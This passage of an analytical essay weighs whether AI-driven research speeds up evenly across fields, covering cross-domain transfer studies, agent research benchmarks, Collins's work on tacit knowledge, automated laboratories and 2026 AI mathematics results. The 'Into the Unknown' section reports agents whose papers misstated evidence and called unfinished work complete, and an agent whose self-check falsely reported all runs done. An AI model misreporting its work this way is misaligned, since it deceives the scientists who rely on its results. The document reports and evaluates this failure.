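where Vᵢ is how well the agent achieves its goals in environment i and wᵢ is the weight of that environment. The weights are where a pluralist would object. Take an agent that scores 0.9 at proofs and 0.2 in the laboratory, and another that scores 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights the first agent comes out ahead, by 0.55 to 0.50. If the laboratory counts for 60%, the second agent wins by 0.52 to 0.48.

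Pluralists' favourite examples come from biology. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has walked, which works very well on bare ground but would fail in a forest full of obstacles. A realist can reply that ants and humans have different solutions to the same abstract problem, planning a route. Pluralists answer that human observers impose that description, and that the ant has a different problem because it is a different animal in a different place. Oldenburg and colleagues point out a drawback of pluralism, which is that if every survival strategy counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

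The five benchmarks are too alike for Krakauer's 90% to show that models are converging on one general ability. All five consist of short written problems with known answers, and none requires a model to choose an experiment. A pluralist would therefore be right to reject the realist's view that the figure is a sign of convergence. But an agent doesn't need a single underlying intelligence to be good at many sciences. The pace of research depends on whether progress in one field makes progress in the next easier, and researchers can test that without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

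### Training in one field and testing in another

Several groups have run such tests on small models. *REASONING GYM* (2025) describes a collection of puzzles that a computer can generate and mark. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on one category of puzzle, then tested it on other categories. Training on games barely improved the model at games, but its scores rose by 21.8% in algebra and 13.1% on a set of cognitive puzzles. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep track of several constraints at once.

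*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar experiment that included science questions. Training in other domains clearly improved the model's performance in mathematics, programming and science. It helped little with logic puzzles, simulation problems and questions about tables, where the model improved mainly when it trained on them directly. Scores on easier mathematics and programming tests rose readily after training in other domains, but the researchers concluded that advanced skill in a domain requires training on examples from that domain.

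Their explanation is that the model already knew a lot of mathematics, programming and science from the text it had read, and that training on almost anything taught it to use this knowledge. Other researchers had found that some models improve at mathematics even when the rewards have little to do with whether the answers are right. If this explanation is correct, the transfer came more from what the model had read about each field than from methods the fields share. This also suggests that transfer will be weakest in the fields scientists have written about least, as the separate-crafts view would predict for much laboratory work. But training on all the domains together worked at least as well as training on a single one.

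Some apparent transfer between fields has another cause. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then took MATH-500, a test of ordinary mathematics problems. The original model scored 13%. The score rose to 55% after imitation training, in which a model copies worked examples, and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The original model had scored so low largely because it did not put its answers in the required format, which imitation training taught it to do. The 10 points gained from reinforcement learning are better evidence of a more general improvement, but they only show transfer from one part of mathematics to another.

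*MedCalc-R1* (2026) reports a skill carrying over to more distant fields. The researchers trained a model to do medical calculations, rewarding it for using the right formula as well as for getting the right answer. The model also improved on school arithmetic and on a test of graduate-level science. The researchers think it learned to follow explicit rules carefully, which is useful well beyond medicine. They too found that imitation tended to teach superficial patterns, while reinforcement learning carried over better to unfamiliar tasks.

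These experiments refute the strongest form of the separate-crafts view, on which training in one field does nothing for another. They are weak evidence about research, because every test used questions with known answers. A habit of checking each step would help a model with an exam in any science, but it may not help the model judge which of ten plausible experiments is worth three months of a laboratory's time.

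### Fifteen projects from the national laboratories

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can finish real projects. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. Nobody had published these projects, and the scientists thought they would deserve publication if done well. The projects came from quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and a few other fields, and an agent could do all of them on a computer. One was to find where a standard theory of plasma stops agreeing with detailed simulations. About half were exploratory in this way, with no single score to improve.

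Nine agents attempted each project. They had the original paper, its code and data, powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. They also had a list of the conditions that the finished paper had to meet, which fell into three groups:

- The work had to be honest, with every number traceable to the record of an experiment.
- The paper and its files had to be complete.
- The results had to meet the scientist's standard for success.

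None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed on honesty. The text didn't match the code in 90 papers, the numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and unfinished work was described as complete in 68. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 honest papers out of 15. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had 6, Claude Opus 5.5 had 4, and the other six agents had none.

A single unmet condition was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the conditions on the science and the required files. An agent with an independent 84% chance of meeting each of 20 such conditions would meet all of them only about 3% of the time. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions for scientific success, 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed. The same model also did the grading, which may have raised its scores a little, since AI judges tend to favour their own work.

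These results count against the claim that agents can already finish any project a scientist gives them, but they don't clearly support the view that each field requires separate skills. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that the most common fault, present in 58 of them, was that the agent checked its own work too leniently. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check for missing results, but based it on the schedule rather than the plan, so the program reported that all 41 runs were complete. This mistake was unrelated to the subject of the paper. If agents' main weakness is a general lack of care, a company that fixes this should see its agents improve in all these fields at once.

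### One prompt for six fields

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University report much more encouraging results from some of the same models. They gave groups of agents a short description of a field, a collection of papers, the usual software and an instruction to make progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. They had spent months building more elaborate research tools and eventually decided that the tools mostly got in the way.

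The agents produced material in every field tried, using the same procedure with changes only to the description of the field and the software. The table shows what they had written by 25 September 2026.

| Field | Potential papers | Complete drafts | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization with whole-number choices | 22 | 14 | 937 |
| Quantum algorithms for optimization | 15 | 5 | 567 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 | 1 | 49 |
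| Transport theory (how substances spread) | 2 | 1 | 54 |
| Aggregation (how particles clump together) | 2 | 1 | 59 |
| Catalysis | 8 proposals for experiments | – | 33 |

One draft disproves a published conjecture in optimization, and its main result is proved in Lean. Most of the other drafts report advances of ordinary size. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and estimated that a full review would take them months. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at pay-per-use prices.

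The table doesn't measure how good agents are at each field, because the two researchers work on optimization themselves, didn't give every field the same amount of computing, and decided when to ask for drafts. The more informative difference is between the five theoretical fields, where the agents produced candidate results, and catalysis (the last row), where they could produce only proposals that somebody still has to test in a laboratory. This is what we would expect if research skill is fairly general and the pace of research depends on how quickly feedback arrives.

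GPT-6 Astra did much of the work in the Purdue study, yet it failed all fifteen projects in *Into the Unknown*. These findings are compatible because the Purdue agents could choose their own problems and drop ideas that weren't working. An agent that succeeds at one idea in ten can fill a repository this way, but it will usually disappoint a scientist who wants the answer to one particular question. The grading also differed, with independent agents checking the Purdue results and scientists writing the conditions in *Into the Unknown*. Agents may therefore speed up a field more if its members can use whatever results turn up, which mathematicians can often do but an engineer who needs a specific battery material often can't.

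### Benchmark scores and real work

The newsletter SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark, GDPx, that tests the same models on tasks in eleven fields, including biology, materials science, chip design, finance, law, AI self-improvement and alignment (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). When it launched in early November, the best model scored 12% overall. Three weeks later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering. A model can evidently lead overall and still be mediocre in one field, even one as close to its makers' own work as software.

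Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which is harder to grade by computer. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded tasks such as planning a research project and designing a graphic by the standards they apply to human colleagues. The test covered eleven tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

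In November the group repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is a good reason not to infer from a high index score that a model can do a researcher's job. However, a handful of tasks from one organization is a small sample, and the result may partly reflect the kind of work Epoch AI does.

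### Small models that beat large ones

The biggest and broadest models don't always win in molecular biology, so general ability isn't all that matters. Stanford HAI reports that MSAPairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters, beat the previous leading methods on a standard benchmark, and that GPN-Star, a genome model with 200 million parameters, beat one 200 times larger, with 40 billion. Both small models make up for their size by using aligned sequences from related species, which show directly which parts of a protein or genome evolution has preserved.

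This is weaker evidence against the general-skill view than it looks. Evo 2, a genome model of that size, was trained on DNA rather than on the whole of science, so a comparison with it is between two specialists. The result shows that knowledge of a field can matter more than size, but it doesn't show that breadth is useless. In physics, breadth seems to have helped. GPhyT, a model trained on simulations of many kinds of physical system, did up to 29 times better than specialised models and could handle problems outside its training data. Many physical systems obey similar equations, as Ho's proposal for an AI polymath assumes, whereas a genome is full of historical accidents that can't be learned from other subjects.

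Predicting the effect of a mutation is also only one step of research. A general agent can use a specialised model as a biologist uses a microscope, so being worse than the model at that step need not make it a worse researcher. Claude used image-processing software in this way in the vault project. The small models do suggest that each field needs its own data for such tools, and that either someone who knows the field has to build them or agents will have to learn how.

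### An experiment that would decide the matter

Nobody has directly tested whether practice at research in one field makes an agent better at research in another. A good test would start from three copies of the same model. One would train on mathematics and programming, another on biological research, and the third, as a control, only on how to format and submit answers, so that gains from learning the format wouldn't be mistaken for skill carried over from another field. All three would attempt the same unpublished biology projects, and biologists who didn't know which copy had done the work would grade it.

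If M, B and F are the success rates of the copies trained on mathematics, biology and format, a simple measure of transfer is

T = (M − F) / (B − F).

If the control succeeds at 10% of the projects, the mathematician at 25% and the biologist at 40%, then T is 0.5, which means training on mathematics gave half the benefit of training on biology. A value near 1 would support the view that research is one skill, and a value near 0 would support the view that each field requires its own skill.

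Testing the feedback view requires another comparison, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes a suitable design. It keeps the training method fixed while separately varying the subject of the questions and how answers earn a reward. In this case, some copies of the AI would train on biology problems that a computer can mark and others on biology problems that only an expert can judge, with a similar split in mathematics. If success at the projects depended more on the type of marking than on the subject, feedback would be the better explanation.

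All the copies would have read a great deal of biology before the experiment began, so T would measure only what practice adds to reading. That is the practical question anyway, because every research agent starts out well read. The main obstacle is size, because reliably telling a success rate of 25% from one of 40% takes about 150 projects per copy. That is ten times as many as *Into the Unknown* has, and many biology projects would need months in a laboratory. An easier version could use projects that laboratories have finished but not yet published, and compare the experiments and explanations an agent proposes with what the scientists found. Co-Scientist's match with Penadés's unpublished answer was one such comparison, but it lacked the other copies needed to show where the skill came from.

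## Can machines acquire or do without unwritten knowledge?

Research agents start out with broad knowledge of the written literature, but practitioners in every field know things they have never written down. If that knowledge is essential and machines can't acquire it, the laboratory sciences may stay slow however well agents reason. Much of the best evidence comes from the British sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent decades watching physicists try to copy one another's experiments.

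### Copying a laser

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Plenty had been written about the laser by then, and several people had tried to build it from written sources alone, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded. The laboratories that got it working had learned from one that already had a laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between them.

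Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But even scientists who wanted to help often didn't know what mattered. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example. The laser needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery, and someone working from a circuit diagram would probably put it on the bench. A group with a working laser had mounted theirs upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This shortened the wire between the two, and a long wire has too much inductance (a tendency to resist sudden changes in current) for the laser to work. A visitor could copy the frame and build a working laser without thinking about inductance.

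Instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One design needed curved electrodes, and the laboratory that supplied the equations for the curve gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. One group found electrodes that exact impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both worked perfectly well.

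### Measuring sapphire

Collins found a longer delay among physicists who were planning detectors for gravitational waves. They wanted mirrors made of a material with a high quality factor, or Q, which measures how long an object rings after something sets it vibrating. If f is the frequency and τ is the time in which the vibration shrinks to about 37% of its original size, then

Q = πfτ.

A high Q means less noise in the detector. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so τ was up to about 53 minutes. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) recounts that for some 20 years nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷, which corresponds to a τ of less than seven minutes.

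In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They still couldn't measure a high Q. Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week's work they measured one above 10⁸.

By then the Glasgow group had picked up Checkhov's way of working. He would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed a reading, whereas they would have accepted it after a morning. He pumped less air out of the chamber for trial runs, which halved the wait, and hung the crystal from a much shorter thread. The thread also needed the right amount of grease, which nobody could put into words. He sometimes greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Only some people's skin turned out to be suitable, so the group noted in its notebooks whose grease was on the thread.

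Braginsky's team had already published some of this in a book, where they wrote that a fatty film was important, suggested pork fat, and included a diagram with a very short thread. But the grease was one detail among many, and a reader could easily take the diagram for a rough sketch. The physicists in Glasgow learned which details to take seriously by watching someone who had succeeded.

It is debatable how far these cases generalize. Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) retold the sapphire story and called the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". Both cases involved difficult experiments that were new or had stayed in one laboratory, and Collins attributes only some of the 20-year delay to missing tacit knowledge. Routine measurements, such as the acidity of a solution, rarely require a week with an expert. But researchers at the frontier have to do new and difficult experiments.

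### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins later decided that his early work had run three things together. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates them as follows.

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realize that anyone needs telling. Much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind.
- Somatic tacit knowledge lives in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle.
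- Collective tacit knowledge lives in a community. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but Collins thinks that judging whether the loaf is good enough depends on what a society expects of bread.

He believes that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic (bodily) knowledge, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". Since the three usually occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them, a newcomer to a laboratory can't easily tell which one is missing. The difference matters for a machine because a better notebook might supply relational knowledge, while somatic knowledge may require a robot.

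### Writing down what went wrong

Relational knowledge should be the easiest for AI to acquire, since somebody only has to record it. In his sapphire paper, Collins proposed that experimenters report how hard a result was to get. In his made-up example, a team states that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven.

To see why this would help, suppose a method works in one run out of 20 even when done properly. A laboratory that tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing it work, and might wrongly conclude that the original result was a mistake. The chance of 60 failures in a row is below 5%, so giving up at that point would be more reasonable. An agent would also need to know the success rate to decide how long to persist.

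Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, want scientists to record their failures too. Scientists now share this knowledge over lunch or a beer at a conference, and a laboratory loses part of it when a technician retires. Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest that AI could help keep laboratory notebooks and compile guides to common failures from them. They also propose an experiment in which one model is trained only on what worked in a field and another on what failed as well. The 2016 study of failed attempts to make crystals gives some reason to expect that the second model would do better. Laboratories may not want to share their know-how, however, because it gives them an advantage over competitors.

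Agents could also collect unwritten knowledge themselves. In the essay *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, Qi (2026), a theoretical physicist at Stanford, recommends starting them on routine work such as adjusting instruments and cleaning data, where they would see the failed trials and small decisions that authors leave out of papers. Qi imagines that scientists could eventually publish the agent along with the paper, so that readers could ask it why the team chose a certain approximation or what else they had tried.

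This would avoid one of the main limits on the spread of craft knowledge. Checkhov could be in only one laboratory at a time, but any number of laboratories could consult copies of an agent that had worked beside him. However, an agent learns only from what its instruments record. A log of voltages and gas pressures from the TEA laser would not have shown where the capacitor was, though a photograph would have. Qi also concedes that current models are poor at learning continuously from a few examples, which is how a new student learns in a laboratory. The essay offers a plan rather than results, so it is still unknown how much of a craft agents would learn this way.

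### What agents miss in the written record

Agents also miss some of what scientists do write down. In *VerifiedLab*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns papers about perovskite solar cells, a type made with a thin crystalline film, into records with 97 entries each. They tested 18 language models on 100 papers that experts had annotated.

The models did best with numbers that appeared only once in a paper and worst with entries made up of several parts, each belonging to a particular layer or device. They often made mistakes in the list of a cell's layers or the concentrations of its ingredients, but almost always got the speed or duration of spin-coating (spreading a liquid into a thin film by spinning the surface under it) right. When a paper left out the conditions of a stability test, the models often made them up. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but had trouble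 with the same entries. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models have enough knowledge of chemistry but have difficulty keeping each value attached to the step it came from.

This weakness is a problem for an agent that is supposed to repeat an experiment, but it looks fixable. When the researchers gave written rules to a second model that checked the entries, it agreed with the experts on all but a few decisions in a thousand.

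They then processed 10,258 papers and trained several kinds of model to predict a cell's efficiency from its recipe. All of them did clearly better than guessing the average on cells reported in 2025, after the period covered by the training data. A model that used the whole recipe also did better than the same kind of model using a short list of expert-chosen features. So the published recipes contain useful details that are missing from the experts' list.

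However, the database includes only the best device from each paper. An agent could learn from it what successful cells have in common, but not which small changes ruined earlier attempts. It couldn't recover unpublished failures by reading the papers more carefully, either.

### Novices at the bench

Bodily knowledge is harder to put into a database. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better in early 2025 than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. These were written questions, so they did not test how much a model could help someone at a laboratory bench.

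Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomized trial. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. The participants worked without a teacher for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled a virology project. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

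Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before getting stuck. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

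The trial was too small to settle the question because far fewer people finished the core tasks than expected. The organizers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A lack of hands-on skill is only one possible reason why excellent test scores led to so little at the bench. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the organizers had expected to be hard without a mentor. In another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, a problem unrelated to manual skill.

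Still, the results for work on a computer are strikingly different. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and measures of success. The review also notes that people with some training may gain more, since they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. A trial with novices is therefore weak evidence of how much AI speeds up an experienced biologist, and the models have improved a good deal since 2025.

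### Robots in place of hands

A robot doesn't have to learn a technician's skill the way a technician does. A machine that dispenses liquids needs no feel for a pipette, and it can repeat a movement thousands of times. Automated laboratories work best when engineers can break an experiment into standard steps that use standard containers.

In 2020, for example, chemists at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that moved between ordinary laboratory instruments. It carried out 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture of catalysts about six times as active as its starting mixture. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had planned more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein without living cells by 40%. Both projects involved mixing many small samples and measuring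 a single quantity in each. A robot that operates on a mouse or repairs a vacuum pump would need much more of what Collins calls somatic knowledge.

The best-known dispute about automated laboratories concerns the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023, its team reported in *Nature* that in 17 days the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it had attempted. Software proposed recipes based on the literature, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray instrument examined the products. If a product wasn't the intended one, the system could try another recipe. It tried 355 recipes in all, and 37% worked.

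Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton, soon objected. In a 2024 paper, they and their colleagues examined each product and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues criticized how the A-Lab identified its products, not how its robots handled the powders. X-rays scattered by a powder produce a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. To interpret the pattern, a chemist adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated peaks match the measured ones. They found that the A-Lab's software had done this badly.

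The software also did not account for disorder. A computer may predict a new compound in which two metals occupy separate, fixed positions. In the real powder, they may share the same positions at random, and chemists may have known that disordered material for decades. The critics thought that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials of this kind.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, agreed that a person could have analysed the samples better, but said that the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The A-Lab had automated the chemists' manual work before it could match their judgement. Ceder's group has since developed Dara, a program that considers several explanations of the same X-ray pattern instead of settling on one. A good crystallographer does the same, so this part of the craft could be written into a program.

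### What a community knows

Some judgements seem to belong to a whole group of experts. Collins once sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper arguing that the standard type of detector could not work. The author was a physics professor, and one reader remarked that he clearly knew how to write a scientific paper, but none of the physicists intended to look into it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and the paper looked like another attack on relativity, a subject they thought physicists had finished with.

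Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to one another, and that language models have no access to these conversations. A model might work out from citations which papers people ignore, but a radical new idea also starts with no citations. Physicists sometimes consider a wild idea because they respect the person who proposed it.

This argument is stronger for new questions than for old ones. When Collins and Thorne asked a range of language models whether vaccines cause autism, all of them gave the experts' answer, because experts had written it down many times. Even for new questions, an agent could look up some of the physicists' reasons, such as the author's thin record and the obscure journal. Researchers could easily test whether agents weigh these reasons as physicists do by giving them a mixture of fringe papers and unorthodox papers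 that later proved right, and asking which deserve a second look.

In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Zhang (2026) makes a similar case about social science. Zhang works with an agent system that covers everything from choosing a research question to answering reviewers. According to Zhang, an agent can produce a competent plan for studying residential segregation, but it can't tell whether leading scholars are tired of that approach, whether a current dispute makes this a bad time for it, or whether a particular editor would be sympathetic. Sociologists learn these things over years of attending conferences and having papers rejected.

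Zhang offers this as a conceptual framework, not a test result, and the claim that AI has none of this knowledge is probably too strong, because editors' tastes show in what they publish. Zhang's own system draws on notes about 127 published papers and adapts its writing to 22 journals. Some of the missing knowledge has more to do with careers than with discovery. An agent that misjudges an editor will have its paper rejected, but the finding may still be true. It is more serious if an agent doesn't know which measures of segregation are distrusted by specialists, because it may rely on a bad measure and get the wrong answer.

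Machines have also already learned something that people cannot put into words. In 2001, Collins's example of the most deeply tacit knowledge was the ability to speak one's native language correctly without knowing how. He thought that people could pass on such abilities only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned to write grammatical English from text. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that they can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. His definition concerns the causes of a system's behaviour rather than how people acquire a skill, so Budding's argument doesn't directly contradict Collins. But it does suggest that a model can learn unwritten rules from enough examples of people following them. The obstacle is again a shortage of examples, since hardly any informal conversations between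 gravitational-wave physicists have been transcribed.

Collins and Thorne accept that this could change, since models can now handle speech. An AI could sit in on a community's conversations much as Collins did for 45 years, though they add that even he lacked a physicist's general training. They also worry about who would decide which conversations a model learns from. Scientists settle this among themselves by being selective about whom they let into the group.

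How much any of this slows agents down depends on the field. Collins and Thorne describe molecular biology as "hypernormal", meaning that its researchers agree on methods and assumptions by the time they finish a PhD, and progress consists mostly of solving set puzzles. They think machines could contribute a lot there, but much less in subjects such as the effects of pandemic lockdowns, where experts' judgements depend partly on their values. If they are right, communal knowledge will be a smaller obstacle in molecular biology than the practical work of running experiments, but often the larger one in the social sciences.

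### Reaching the result another way

A machine may not need the knowledge that it can't acquire. Professional players of the board game Go often can't explain why a move feels right. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the game from its rules alone by playing against itself. It then won 100 games to none against an earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Biologists have traditionally worked out a protein's shape by growing crystals of it, a notoriously unpredictable craft. AlphaFold can often predict the shape well without a crystal, which makes the craft unnecessary for many proteins. However, it learned from about 170,000 known structures, most of which scientists had worked out over decades by growing crystals.

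Krenn's AI program relied less on human examples to design gravitational-wave detectors, and it took no part in the conversations that Collins studied. But the designs exist only on a computer, and anyone who built one would still need to know how to hang its mirrors.

Human scientists also get results without acquiring each other's craft skills. Collins mentions an American group that measured high Qs in glass by an entirely different method, and an Australian group that reported repeating the Russian sapphire result with tungsten wire. He also notes that difficult experiments often become routine once somebody builds a device that anyone can operate. An agent might design an instrument that applies a measured amount of grease to the thread, replacing the technique of rubbing it behind an ear.

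Persistence may be enough if the agent can tell when it has succeeded. Collins's imaginary team needed 165 runs to get its first good result. At two hours a run, a robot working day and night would finish that many in two weeks. This could work for sapphire because nearly every mistake in the experiment makes the Q look lower than it is, so a high reading is probably right whoever obtains it. The A-Lab had no such signal. Its software could misidentify a known material as new, so running the lab longer would have produced more doubtful discoveries until somebody improved the analysis.

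## How uneven the acceleration has been so far

Mathematicians track progress with lists of open problems, AI companies with test scores, and drug developers with trials and approvals, which come years after the research behind them. If AI had tripled the number of good drug candidates in January 2026, the effect on the number of approved drugs would probably not appear until the 2030s. So part of the apparent gap between fields comes from how soon the evidence arrives.

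### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

According to Mapping Ignorance's *AI agents threaten the whole field of mathematics* (2026), AI systems began settling decades-old conjectures in April. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven "millennium problems" the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. On 6 October the company released 722 papers on 372 problems, and a solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

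The best attempt to measure the acceleration in mathematics is the analysis by djbinder, who ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The rate rose from less than one a year to 64 a year, an increase of more than 68 times. The new rate is also 16 times that of the best earlier year, when four were resolved.

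The figure of 68 is not a reliable estimate of the speed-up in mathematics. At 64 a year, the remaining 68 problems on the list would be solved in about a year, and the measure would stop working. AI companies also aim their models at famous problems, so progress on less famous ones may be slower. The old rate may also look lower than it was, because a problem solved in 1995 has had thirty years to drop out of the literature.

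A different list gives a similar impression. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, which language models judge by comparing problems in pairs. OpenAI's October release alone included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The models that rank the problems might overrate the kind that models can solve.

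Leech and colleagues also worked out how often OpenAI's model failed. It attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of those 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted. Each result typically cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, less than a typical late-stage trial of a single drug.

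### How to check a 199-page proof

One of the October papers is 199 pages long and concerns the Riemann zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and study where it equals zero. Apart from a well-understood family, all its zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below x, and each of these zeros adds a wave to the true count. The wave's height grows about as fast as x^β, where β is the zero's real part. The Riemann hypothesis is that β is always 1/2.

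Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin sliver at the edge of this strip, and the sliver narrows higher up. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip. It also means that the standard formula for the number of primes below x is off by at most roughly x^(7/8). There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the theorem limits the error there to about 10⁷⁰. The proof combines two existing methods of comparison, using a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers are left after crossing out multiples of primes.

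Following that argument could take a specialist months, but it could be checked without being followed, because OpenAI also published the proof in Lean. A small program at the core of Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, whether or not anyone understands why the step is there. A person then needs to read only the statement of the theorem. Here it is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for a mistake or a trick. Outsiders repeated the check within days.

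A counterexample can be even easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture, one of the first conjectures refuted in 2026, is about polynomial formulas that move points. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the formulas, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then other polynomials can move every point back. A counterexample is a set of formulas that has a constant non-zero determinant but sends two different points to the same place, and algebra software can confirm both properties almost instantly.

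Most of the October results were harder to check than either of these. Only 21% were counterexamples, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), expected going through all the proofs to take months.

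### Whether a solved problem is progress

Six weeks after the 7/8 theorem, the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis replaced 7/8 with 1/2 and made the earlier result a special case. Both results count in a list of solved problems, but someone interested only in primes now needs just the second.

The mathematician David Bessis gives a deeper reason to distrust such lists. In *Mathematica* (2024 in English), he distinguishes the official mathematics of definitions and proofs from a "secret" mathematics that goes on in people's heads. Mathematicians work on something for years, and things that made no sense to them gradually become obvious. On this view, a famous problem is valuable largely because of the intuition people develop while trying to solve it. If a machine solves it first, they learn the answer but may never develop that intuition.

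A human mathematician had a similar effect in the 1970s, when William Thurston proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he recalled that mathematicians began advising one another not to enter the subject because he was cleaning it out. The field emptied within a few years, although he thought plenty of interesting work remained. Thurston thought he had given people proofs when they wanted his way of thinking. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining the background, and that subject grew.

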